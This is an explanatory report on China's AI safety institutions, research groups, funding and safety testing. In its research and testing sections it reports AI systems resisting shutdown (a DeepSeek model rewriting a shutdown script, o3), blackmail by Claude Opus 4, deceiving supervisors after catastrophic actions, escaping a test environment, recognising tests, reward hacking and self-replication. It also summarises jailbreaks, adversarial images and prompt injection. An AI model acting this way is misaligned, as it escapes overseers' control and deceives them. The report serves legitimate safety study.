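CnAISDA's membership also matches ability only loosely. TC260 is not a member, while CCID is, though it has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID might provide coordination, as it does for industry associations, or represent development interests against safety interests, and neither role has much to do with testing.

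Chinese institutions were also less capable on frontier risk when China chose a network than they are today. AI Frontiers found that they had done little on risks such as strategic deception until Shanghai AI Lab published its evaluations in July 2025, five months after the network's launch.

A better explanation of why China has not built a national institute since then is that existing bodies had the capacity to develop safety testing without one. CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, and the authorities began work on another benchmark in July, as Chen reported. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties, and envisage outside bodies testing and auditing open models.

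Some tests might need a stand-alone institute. Asia Society found no sign that China's technical bodies have the relationships with biosecurity and cybersecurity agencies needed to test models under classified conditions. A university laboratory cannot easily find out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, because the relevant knowledge is secret and dangerous. The argument that China's existing bodies have enough capacity will look strong if Beijing gives this work to CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab, but considerably weaker if it creates a new organisation.

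### Sparing developers new duties

Singer and colleagues also argue that a network gives the party regulatory flexibility and lets China join international discussions without binding safety requirements that could hold back its developers. The party does have this flexibility, since it can still assign responsibility for frontier models to anyone it likes. But flexibility is hard to test as a motive, because almost any delay preserves it.

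The claim about developers is easier to check, and it is the weakest of the explanations. The British and American institutes impose no binding requirements, so China could have copied them without burdening companies. Beijing has also increased developers' duties while still not creating an institute. In May 2026 the internet regulator issued joint guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by their agents and recovering from it.

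A narrower version is more believable. A national institute that published results for named models could embarrass Chinese companies at home and lose them customers abroad. CAICT has generally kept the models in its published results anonymous, which suggests that this is a concern. If an official tester regularly named the models it criticised, that would be evidence that the concern had faded.

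### Growth first

Economic growth has taken priority over safety in Chinese AI policy since at least 2023. The government softened its rules on generative AI between the draft and the final version that year, as it tried to revive the economy after the pandemic lockdowns. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which rivalled leading American systems. Within weeks the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi.

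DeepSeek's success may help explain why CnAISDA received so little attention in China, but it cannot explain the choice of a network, since Zeng had shown the name four months before R1 came out. The broader preference for growth does not fully explain the choice either, because Britain and the United States also want growth from AI and have kept their institutes. The British institute started with a budget of £50 million a year, which would be a minor expense for the Chinese state.

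Recent official language is mixed. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), but in the same sentence makes preventing risks the starting point and the goal. Its preface warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement and may develop beyond human prediction and control. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

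If a preference for growth were the only obstacle, this rising concern should have brought an institute closer, but so far it has mainly produced more rules and standards. A serious accident would be a stronger test. Singer and colleagues expect that one could quickly shift the leadership's attention from innovation to risk. If China then created an institute, that would indicate that low priority had been much of the problem.

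### Divided authority

Divided authority alone cannot explain why China has no institute, because the United States created one despite its own divisions. Asia Society describes a similar problem in both countries but says it is structured differently in China, where it calls the system "fragmented by design". Since the 2022 party congress, Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders instead of putting all of AI policy under one of them. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits above the internet regulator. Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology policy, and Zhang Guoqing oversees industry. A national institute would have to report to someone, and each of these leaders would have reason to object if it reported to another. With a network of research institutions, China does not have to choose which leader would be in charge.

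However, this does not settle the matter. The internet regulator and the security ministries, which have much of the power to enforce rules, have no institution of their own among CnAISDA's eight members.

Agreement may have become harder since 2024. In the September 2026 article calling for a risk control system, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as a new strategic battleground among major powers, according to China Daily. He also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. Yao told CnAISDA's workshop in July that safety depends on open methods and reproducible evaluations, according to Tsinghua AIIG. One institute would struggle to work that openly and also run the secret tests that a security ministry worried about foreign cyberweapons would probably want.

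Geopolitechs suggests an even simpler explanation, that CnAISDA may have taken its form because the research institutions lacked unified leadership and the government either had not made up its mind or was content with things as they were. Vice Premier Zhang led China's delegation to the Paris summit as Xi's special envoy, but the organisers of the CnAISDA launch listed no minister among their guests. If the government had firmly chosen CnAISDA as its national institute, it would probably have given the launch more prominence.

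If divided command is the reason, a decision at the top would change things quickly. Asia Society thinks the planned talks with Washington could force China to concentrate frontier-model testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA members with more authority. If Xi ordered that and the ministries still produced nothing, the problem would be a lack of capacity or interest rather than divided command.

The evidence favours a combination of explanations. The wish for a voice abroad best explains why China created a body at all and launched it in Paris. Rivalry and the limited means of the professors who promoted the idea best explain why that body was a network. It lacks staff and powers, most likely because the leadership had other priorities and had not decided who should be in charge. These judgements rest on circumstantial evidence, since nobody has published an inside account of the decision.

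### Mostly talk, or a sensible use of existing capacity

Eight months after CnAISDA's launch, Elmgren, Singer and Guest asked in AI Frontiers whether it was a serious national commitment or "mostly talk". They found it had taken little substantive action on global-scale risks. Geopolitechs had been harsher at the outset, questioning whether a list of institutions without an agenda, authority or resources mattered much.

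The favourable view is that a network builds on what China already had. It costs almost nothing, draws on experienced people and gives foreigners a point of contact. AI Frontiers credits CnAISDA's panels in Shanghai with introducing many in the audience to subjects such as technical verification (ways to check that countries are keeping an AI agreement). Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA's real influence to come through its members, who have gained political weight from the successful launch.

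CnAISDA's critics and defenders can both be right, because the critics are judging CnAISDA's own work while the defenders are judging the institutions behind it. The defence depends on those institutions together being able to do the whole job, but several Chinese experts have proposed arrangements that suggest they cannot.

### Chinese proposals for a central body

In September 2024, while the contest was still open, participants from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab joined Western scientists in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their joint statement urged states to develop domestic authorities that could detect and respond to catastrophic AI risks. Developers would have to show these authorities, through evaluations and other evidence, that they were not crossing agreed red lines. Such an authority would have far more power than CnAISDA, and more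 than the British or American institute.

Legal scholars have since called for similar functions without specifying who should perform them. In early 2026 a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined changes to its model AI law, an unofficial draft meant to influence legislators. The changes would require monitoring, early warning and emergency response for the "extreme safety risks" of the most general models. A second group, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law, asked for technical safety standards and accountability for extreme risks. As AI Safety in China describes them, neither text proposes a national institute to do this work.

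Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school in Shanghai, made the most concrete proposal, a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center that would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators and use one set of methods and standards. They think China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models, track how those models spread, and find backdoors in foreign ones.

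The centre would sort models by capability and by how widely they could spread:

| Level of risk | Kind of model |
|---|---|
| Limited | Low capability or restricted distribution |
| Medium | Possible harmful uses, but controllable distribution |
| High | High capability and a serious threat in malicious hands |

Liao and Zhang do not think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capabilities could change this quickly. The centre they propose would be narrower than a national safety institute, dealing only with open models, but it would be permanent and include regulators. It would also cover the kind of release for which Chinese developers are best known. For now, some of the revealing tests of Chinese models take place abroad. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of its testing environment during a test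 by the British institute.

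## Which universities and institutes do the technical work

Universities produce most of China's published technical research on AI safety, which has grown quickly. By one count, researchers in China published 57 papers on the safety of the most advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 15 a month two years earlier. Most of the groups doing this research have no formal role in CnAISDA, except through a parent university.

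### Two ways to draw up a list

Elmgren and Guest wrote *Chinese AISI Counterparts* to help foreign safety institutes decide whom to approach in China. They reviewed English-language reporting on Chinese AI governance, then searched Google, the Chinese search engine Sogou and Chinese government websites. Their Chinese search terms included two translations of "AI safety institute", as well as "AI safety" combined with words for testing, standards or diplomacy.

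A body made the list only if it performed at least one function of a safety institute and belonged to the government or had close links to it. If safety was a minor part of its work, it also needed more than one sign of activity, such as several publications. These rules excluded most university groups and companies, and agencies that only fund research.

For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI instead counted papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It included only research on large models or on AI for science, which excluded many safety papers about smaller models. The last two or three authors listed on a paper usually direct the research, so Concordia AI defined a "key group" as one with at least one researcher in that position on three or more papers.

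The same work can appear under different institutions depending on the method. A team at Peking University led a widely cited 2023 survey of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Elmgren and Guest discuss the survey under Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen because its director, Gao Wen, was a co-author. Concordia AI's inventory is the better guide to who does the research, though Elmgren and Guest's better shows who has contacts in government.

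### From 15 papers a month to 57

Concordia AI's 2024 edition gives the baseline. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports the figures from the July 2026 edition.

| Period | Papers per month | Key groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to about October 2023 | 6 (average) | 13 |
| Six months to about April 2024 | nearly 15 (average) | 11 |
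| June 2025 | around 36 | |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

Concordia AI's second list had fewer key groups than its first only because Concordia raised its standard for inclusion. It removed five groups that had published too little, listed two Tsinghua groups as one and added four new groups. Of the 28 groups in the 2026 edition, 20 are at universities.

The growth is probably real, but the table makes it look more precisely measured than it is. The last two figures are for single months, and researchers tend to post more papers around conference deadlines. A key group needs at least three papers, so some of the new key groups may be older groups that now publish more. AI research as a whole has also expanded since 2024, so without a count of all Chinese AI papers, nobody can tell whether safety's share has increased.

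Alignment was the most common subject in the 2024 data. The data included little research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, partly because much of it uses models too small to be counted. Concordia AI also noticed that evaluations had shifted from toxic language and bias towards power-seeking and help with chemical or biological weapons.

### Shanghai AI Lab

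Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one in ten of the papers in the 2026 edition, according to EconoTimes. The Shanghai city government funds the laboratory, which may also receive national money. It opened in 2020 under Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of SenseTime, a computer vision company that the United States has sanctioned for its role in surveillance in Xinjiang. Some researchers have worked for both the laboratory and SenseTime. Tang died in late 2023, and Zhou Bowen, who had been an IBM researcher for many years, succeeded him.

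The laboratory's early safety work was mostly benchmarks. SALAD-Bench, from 2024, includes more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. FLAMES tests whether a model's answers meet common standards of harmlessness and respect Chinese values such as harmony. Another project, PsySafe, gave AI agents working in groups the "dark triad" of human personality traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) to see how the group's behaviour changed.

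Models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly from examples in ordinary language, and researchers at the laboratory found that this training often fails when the request is written as code. They rewrote harmful requests as programming tasks, with the harmful part hidden in the code, and the models they tested complied more than 80% of the time.

### BAAI and Peng Cheng Laboratory

The Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund BAAI, which runs one of China's most prestigious AI conferences. BAAI's main contribution to safety testing before 2025 was FlagEval, an open platform that mostly measures what models can do but also has a category for "safety and values".

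That category mixes several meanings of *anquan*. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that it included tests for content that could help with cyberattacks or expose personal information, as well as tests for content "harmful to the national image". In 2024 the category had no tests of whether a model could copy itself to another server or escape human control.

BAAI's dean, Huang Tiejun, had nonetheless been writing about loss of control since at least 2021. That year he and Gao Wen were among the authors of *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, one of the most detailed academic papers in Chinese on how very capable AI might escape human control. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

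1. People may fail to specify the goal they want. A system that has to make people smile could do it by making them happy or by stimulating their facial muscles.
2. AI may become far more capable than humans.
3. A system might follow orders while people can still switch it off and stop once they can't, so good behaviour early on proves little.

The paper proposed more interpretable systems, possibly modelled on the brain, as well as development standards, international cooperation and using evolutionary algorithms to give AI human values. It repeatedly tied the danger to AI becoming conscious. This is the weakest part of the paper, because a system could pursue a badly specified goal without any inner experience. Yoshua Bengio thinks loss of control does not require consciousness. Elmgren and Guest suggest the disagreement may be about terminology, since some definitions of consciousness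 amount to a system's knowledge of itself and its situation.

Gao's Peng Cheng Laboratory is a government-funded centre in Shenzhen that supplies computing power to other researchers. Its staff have published on watermarking and on aligning models with people whose preferences differ. Gao also has unusual access to the leadership. He spoke at the Politburo's 2018 session on AI and later wrote in a party newspaper about keeping AI under human control. The laboratory is also a training ground for cyber defence and attack, with close ties to the Chinese military. It might be well placed to test AI for cyber risks, but foreign institutes would find it an awkward partner.

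### Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

Several groups at Tsinghua, each with its own leader, do technical safety research. Huang Minlie leads work on conversational AI and foundation models. The university's natural language processing laboratory joined the list of key groups in 2024. The Statistical AI and Learning Group specialises in attacks on models.

In one such study, from 2023, that group and the Beijing company RealAI tested whether altered images could fool commercial chatbots. They could not see inside Google's Bard, so they made tiny changes to pictures until open models misread them, then showed the same pictures to Bard, which described them wrongly 22% of the time. The method suits researchers without special access to companies' models, because a flaw found in an open model often exists in a closed one too.

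In a more recent example, Xu Wei's team ran 14,400 simulations in 2025 in which models acted as agents in high-stakes situations, including decisions about nuclear weapons. Some models took catastrophic actions and then deceived their supervisors, though nobody had prompted them to do so. Xu spoke about benchmarks at CnAISDA's workshop in July 2026.

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute is a separate member of CnAISDA but overlaps heavily with Tsinghua. Andrew Yao heads it, and many of its researchers also hold posts at the Tsinghua institute he founded. Its research covers computing broadly, including robotics and quantum information. Its membership gives the network Yao's standing and a presence in Shanghai more than a distinct safety-testing team.

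### Peking University's alignment group

Yang Yaodong leads Peking University's best-known alignment group. The group's 2023 survey received 153 citations in about a year, and the government agency that funds Singapore's safety institute cites it in detail. The survey distinguishes "forward" alignment, which trains a system to behave well, from "backward" alignment, which gathers evidence about whether the training worked. Safety institutes' work is mostly backward alignment.

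The group's paper *Language Models Resist Alignment*, by Ji, Wang and colleagues, won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text (pre-training), then align it with a much smaller set of examples. Ji and colleagues suspected that a model tends to spring back towards its pre-trained behaviour during further training, and named this tendency "elasticity".

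Their first experiment compared how easily models move in each direction:

1. They trained open models from Meta's Llama family on a set of examples in stages, and saved a copy after each stage.
2. They collected answers from every copy.
3. They trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones.
4. They compared the training loss, which measures how badly a model fits the examples. It was consistently lower when a model was moving back towards its earlier behaviour.

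A second experiment looked at how fast good behaviour disappears:

1. The team trained copies of a model on different amounts of good data, such as safe answers to dangerous questions.
2. They then trained each copy on growing amounts of bad data, such as unsafe answers.
3. They scored the model's behaviour after each step.

Safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and it fell fastest in the copies with the most safety training. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pre-training.

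The paper's mathematical explanation treats a model as a device for compressing its training data. New training disturbs the model's fit to all the old data, but especially to the smaller dataset. Alignment data are tiny compared with pre-training data, so alignment degrades much more than what the model learned in pre-training, potentially by orders of magnitude.

The experiments used models that are small by today's standards, and the result may not fully hold for the largest systems of 2026. If it does, open release is riskier, because anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and the paper suggests that undoing the developer's safety work would take little data.

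### Fudan and other universities

At least two groups work on AI safety at Fudan University in Shanghai. The natural language processing group has published on watermarks for generated text, on making models forget dangerous knowledge, and on agents that adapt to social norms. Its ToolSword framework tests models that use outside tools. It looks for failures when a model receives a request, chooses and runs a tool, or passes on the result.

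The other group, in computer security, produced one of the most widely reported Chinese safety papers. In December 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues reported that two open models had made working copies of themselves, Meta's in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The researchers had told the models to do so and supplied the software that let them act, so the trials did not test whether the models would try to replicate unprompted.

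Shanghai Jiao Tong University has two of the 11 key groups on the 2024 list. Researchers at Tianjin University built OpenEval, a benchmark that includes questions about self-awareness and power-seeking. The University of Science and Technology of China worked with Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing on the misuse of AI in chemistry. Microsoft's laboratory and a team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were also key groups, although ByteDance's relevant researchers were in the United States.

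### The Chinese Academy of Sciences

The Chinese Academy of Sciences has safety researchers at two of its institutes in Beijing, but only one, the Institute of Automation, belongs to CnAISDA.

Papers from Zeng Yi's group at the Institute of Automation often list three affiliations together, namely Beijing-AISI, the institute and the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment. Counting organisations rather than people would therefore count much of this work several times. "Superalignment" means aligning AI that is more capable than its human supervisors. The city designates such key laboratories, so the title shows municipal rather than national standing.

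For example, the group's *Jailbreak Antidote* (2024), by Shen, Zhao and colleagues, presents a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then shifted about 5% of that activity along this direction while the model was answering, which required no retraining. A developer can make the shift larger for more safety or smaller for more helpfulness. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it only on open models.

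Zeng has also written about a longer-term aim of having humans and AI adapt their values to each other. This is much harder to test than keeping control, which is the focus of most Western work on superalignment.

The Institute of Computing Technology houses a laboratory devoted to AI safety. Its researchers called it the Academy's Key Laboratory of AI Safety in their 2024 papers and the *State* Key Laboratory of AI Safety in their 2025 papers. The new name marks a promotion to the national level of China's laboratory system, which normally brings steadier support from the central government. It is unclear how much money came with the promotion. Much of the laboratory's research concerns misinformation, search engines and the factual accuracy of language models, reflecting its director Cheng Xueqi's background in analyzing online data.

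The laboratory is the closest thing in China to a national research institute with AI safety in its name. But it is part of a larger institute, and a state key laboratory's job is research, not testing companies' models for the government or representing China abroad. Elmgren and Guest did not profile it, perhaps partly because they searched for the name of a safety institute using the Chinese words for "institute", not "key laboratory".

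### CAICT

CAICT has done third-party AI evaluations since 2018, long before any government had a safety institute. It also runs a key laboratory for AI evaluation under the industry ministry.

Its testing platform is called Fangsheng, after the earliest standard measure in Chinese history. Companies probably take part because a good score helps them sell their products. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the 2024 safety tests covered gender bias, violence and "public order and morality", and also checked models' answers for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". The last two categories suggest some early concern about loss of control, but they are a crude measure of that risk, since a model can write about wanting rights without being able to act on the idea.

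CAICT published a large research report on AI safety in November 2025. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT accepted that artificial general intelligence might escape control, but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Three months later, CAICT nevertheless added loss of control to its own benchmark.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is a non-state organization that describes its work as research, consulting, policy advice and meetings. Much foreign knowledge of Chinese AI safety depends on its newsletter and annual reports. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, attended the Bletchley summit. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters.

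Concordia AI also does technical work of its own. It runs a platform that monitors risks from frontier models and launched the second version in July 2026. In November it published a safety assessment that the developer DeepSeek had commissioned, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The assessment shows how a Chinese third-party test works:

1. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, whatever the outcome. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.
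2. The testers used the model through its programming interface, sending inputs and reading outputs without looking inside.
3. They tested five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. They also tried to break the model's safeguards with attacks that adapted to its responses.
4. They ran the tests with and without guardrails, which are extra protections added around a model, and compared the results with an earlier DeepSeek model and three competitors.
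5. They checked whether test questions had leaked into the model's training data. They also read the logs for signs that the model had recognised a test, refused a task or found an unintended shortcut.

In one set of tests, the model could avoid being switched off by rewriting the script that would shut it down. It did so in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. But according to the logs, the model often recognised this type of benchmark as a test. Concordia AI therefore advises caution in interpreting the results, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. The measured rates could be too high or too low.

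Concordia AI's double role creates some conflicts of interest. Its reports assess a field in which it competes for commissions and cooperates with the bodies it describes, such as CAICT, with which it collected good practice in managing frontier risks in 2024. Even a company with no power over an assessment could respond to a harsh one by hiring someone else next time. These conflicts don't make Concordia AI's paper counts suspect, since its method for them is public, but its assessments of particular institutions would be more convincing with a second source.

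### Who pays for it

Money for Chinese safety research comes mostly from the state, through budgets that do not separate safety from other AI work.

University groups can apply to the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, which has some grant programmes relevant to AI safety. The national government also directly funds institutions such as BAAI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. City and provincial governments pay for much of the rest, and Shenzhen and Guangdong probably fund Peng Cheng Laboratory. The large laboratories also spend their budgets on computing power, model development and talent, so their total funding is a poor guide to what they spend on safety.

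Companies pay for their own safety staff and sometimes for outside tests, as DeepSeek did. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) gives the only recent estimate of staffing, that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. CMLKevin and Sun teach courses that employees of these companies attend, so they have some basis for the figure. However, they gave no breakdown by company and were seeking donations for a project to fill the gap.

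CMLKevin and Sun also explain why the teams might be small. Project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and companies widely see any slowdown in development as too damaging. One result is that companies buy flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. A model that can find the answer in a leaked file learns to cheat instead of solving the task. Two-thirds of the environments in one set that Xiaomi released publicly had such leaks.

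Donations fund little of this work. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs. EconoTimes compared this claim with figures on charitable giving, in which donations for scientific research in China came to 14.6 billion yuan in 2023, roughly 10% of all giving. The figures do not show how much went to AI safety. Foreign charities cannot easily make up the shortfall because they must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects has to pass through that partner's bank account.

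These rules help explain why universities dominate the paper counts. A professor already has a salary, students and access to state grants, while an independent researcher has to find all three.

The share of Chinese AI research spending that goes to safety is unknown. In a 2024 article in *Science*, the Chinese experts Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin and their co-authors called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics. No Chinese laboratory publishes accounts that show whether it comes close, and few Western companies publish such a figure either.

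### What the paper counts leave out

Counting papers gives a minor benchmark the same weight as a result that changes how developers train models. *The State of AI Safety in China* tried to allow for this by looking at who led the groups. In eight of the 11 key groups of 2024, at least one leading safety author had won or been nominated for a best paper award at a major conference, or ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. This indicates that capable scientists had taken up the subject, but it is weaker evidence of the quality of their safety papers, because many of the honours were for earlier work on other subjects.

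The paper counts, which run to dozens a month, also do not show whether the research reaches products. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 models had their own published safety result, and only nine had one at or before launch. Companies may have tested others privately, and the total includes models from years when few developers anywhere published such tests.

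The largest gap between these institutions and the safety institutes in London and Washington is in access to models. The London and Washington institutes have tested some models before release, whereas most of the Chinese studies described here used models that anyone could download or reach through a public interface. Universities can examine and alter the internals of open models, as in the Peking University and Institute of Automation papers, which closed American models rarely allow. But they can do so only once the model is public. Even Concordia AI's assessment for DeepSeek relied on the programming interface. It appeared on 26 November 2026, more than three months after 13 August, which appears to be the date in the "0813" of the model's name.

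## What Chinese safety tests and public platforms have found

CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI run the three Chinese testing programmes that have published the most about the safety of advanced AI. CAICT tests Chinese models and usually withholds their names. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI test Chinese and American models for frontier risk and publish more detail. Their results suggest that Chinese developers have become fairly good at keeping banned content out of their models' answers, but are much worse at making the models refuse harmful tasks.

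### CAICT's hallucination tests

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and runs it with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The first round covered a wide range of subjects, including hostility to humans. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the May 2025 update dealt only with hallucination.

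CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Research Report") gives hallucination rates above 10% for all fifteen models tested, and above 30% for the multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

CAICT advises developers to test for two kinds of hallucination. Factual hallucinations contradict real-world facts. Testers find them by checking answers against authoritative sources or by using a bank of questions with known answers. Faithfulness hallucinations contradict the user's material, such as when a model's summary of a contract includes a deadline that isn't in it. Testers find these by checking the answer against the request and the earlier conversation.

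Hallucination rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so CAICT's figures are a poor basis for comparing these models with models that others have tested. The figures are also weak evidence of frontier risk, since a model that never made up a fact could still help with a cyberattack.

### Coding models and attack code

CAICT came closer to frontier risk in July 2025, when it assessed 15 open models that write computer code. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI. The tests covered three kinds of task:

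- **Text to code:** the model writes a program from a description in ordinary language.
- **Code to code:** the model rewrites an existing program.
- **Code to text:** the model explains what a program does.

The testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malicious software. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", the mildest grade.

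The text-to-code results were the worst. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced methods to bypass the models' safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. The models resisted malicious rewriting tasks in 53.7% of cases. In code-to-text tasks the models made errors, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse.

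This test is more relevant than a quiz on hacking because it used non-experts, and the main worry about such models is that they let unskilled people do what once took training. The 32.7% figure would be more informative alongside a figure for non-experts who had only a search engine, since some attack code is easy to find online and a model that reproduces it adds little to the danger.

CAICT also tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a joint test with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning involved sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new content security risk. Another Chinese reasoning model, which CAICT did not name, produced harmful content at three times the earlier rate when testers tried to provoke it.

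Researchers at Peking University found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree, a standard object in computer science, sent R1 into reasoning that it could not finish. Random characters could have the same effect. An attacker could use such prompts to waste a provider's computing power. The fault has little to do with banned content or loss of control.

### Version 2.0 and the problem of testing for deception

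On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark. AI Safety in China describes it as the most comprehensive overhaul so far. The earlier version covered content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. Version 2.0 adds three areas:

- **Frontier safety:** self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.
- **Scenario safety:** use in particular industries, such as energy, finance and transport.
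- **New applications:** agents and the platforms that run them.

Deception is difficult to test because a deceptive model might behave well only while someone is checking. CAICT's January 2026 report cites research in which reasoning models and agents with memory acted more safely in tests than in real settings. It recommends three methods for dealing with this:

1. Testers can mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, so that it cannot adjust its behaviour to the occasion.
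2. They can disguise a test as an ordinary task to bring out hidden abilities, especially in chemistry and biology.
3. They can monitor the model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

CAICT credits these methods to Western companies and research groups, including Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI. The best-known examples of bad behaviour it cites also involve American models. In one 2025 experiment, OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 trials. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of trials when it faced being switched off. Chinese testers can therefore learn much from published foreign work without formal cooperation, but these examples don't show how often Chinese models behave the same way.

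CAICT's own results on deception have been slow to appear. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new framework, and in April AI Safety in China found it unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks and publish the results. The announced categories that Ding noted included coding models, AI smartphones, model development platforms, and the use of agents to automate security tests. One test would measure how much coding an AI system can do autonomously. That ability is relevant to loss of control, but measuring it cannot show whether a model would try to escape supervision.

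### The 2026 tests of agents

CAICT turned to agents just as they became a public concern in China. OpenClaw, an agent that people can install and connect to their files and accounts, spread rapidly in early 2026. In March, China's national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could cause OpenClaw to leak data, and that the agent might misunderstand what its user wanted. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University found a vulnerability in OpenClaw and published a fix.

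CAICT's tests for the first quarter of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The second-quarter tests covered OpenClaw-type agents and had similar results. Content security was generally under control, apart from some hallucination, but the agents showed high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*.

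The gap between how well models avoid harmful content and how well they avoid harmful actions probably has two causes. First, the law has required Chinese developers to control content for years, so they have had time and reason to build filters. Second, an agent's harmful action may involve no objectionable words. Deleting a file, for instance, can be harmless or disastrous depending on the setting, and a filter that checks only text would miss the difference.

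At WAIC in July 2026, Du Yuejin, a professor at Zhejiang University, gave another reason why agents are hard to secure. An agent combines a model with data, tools, permissions and business processes, and a failure in any of them can spread to the rest, he told a reporter whose article Xinhua carried. Testing the model alone would miss many of these failures. Industry specialists at the event argued that agents need checks throughout their use, not just once before launch.

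### Shanghai AI Lab's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Lab wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in 2025. The framework sets out how a developer should identify serious risks, measure them and decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The lab then tested models against it and published the results in technical reports.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* from AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety team, covers four domains of risk. Misuse involves a malicious person. Loss of control involves a system that undermines human oversight, or people who gradually give up that oversight. Accidents come from mistakes by operators or models in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise when AI spreads faster than institutions can adapt.

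The testers judge a particular danger by considering where a model would operate, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. The same ability can be more or less dangerous depending on the setting. For example, a model that can correct mistakes in laboratory procedures is more worrying if anyone can use it anonymously than if only vetted scientists can.

Two thresholds then divide the results into three zones. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a danger the framework treats as intolerable.

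| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green, below the yellow line | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow, between the lines | Strengthen safeguards and restrict release |
| Red, beyond the red line | Suspend development, release or both |

The system follows the laboratory's "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees.

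The lines make the framework more useful than a ranking because they connect a test result to a decision. But they depend on the quality of the tests, since a yellow line based on an easy test would trigger a warning too early, and one based on a narrow test might never trigger it. The laboratory also has no power to enforce the consequences, so a red result would only be advice to a developer.

### What the Shanghai tests found

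Shanghai AI Lab's first technical report, from July 2025, placed every model in the green or yellow zone. None crossed a red line. The results differed considerably by area:

| Risk area | What the testers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Security puzzles and autonomous attacks | All models green |
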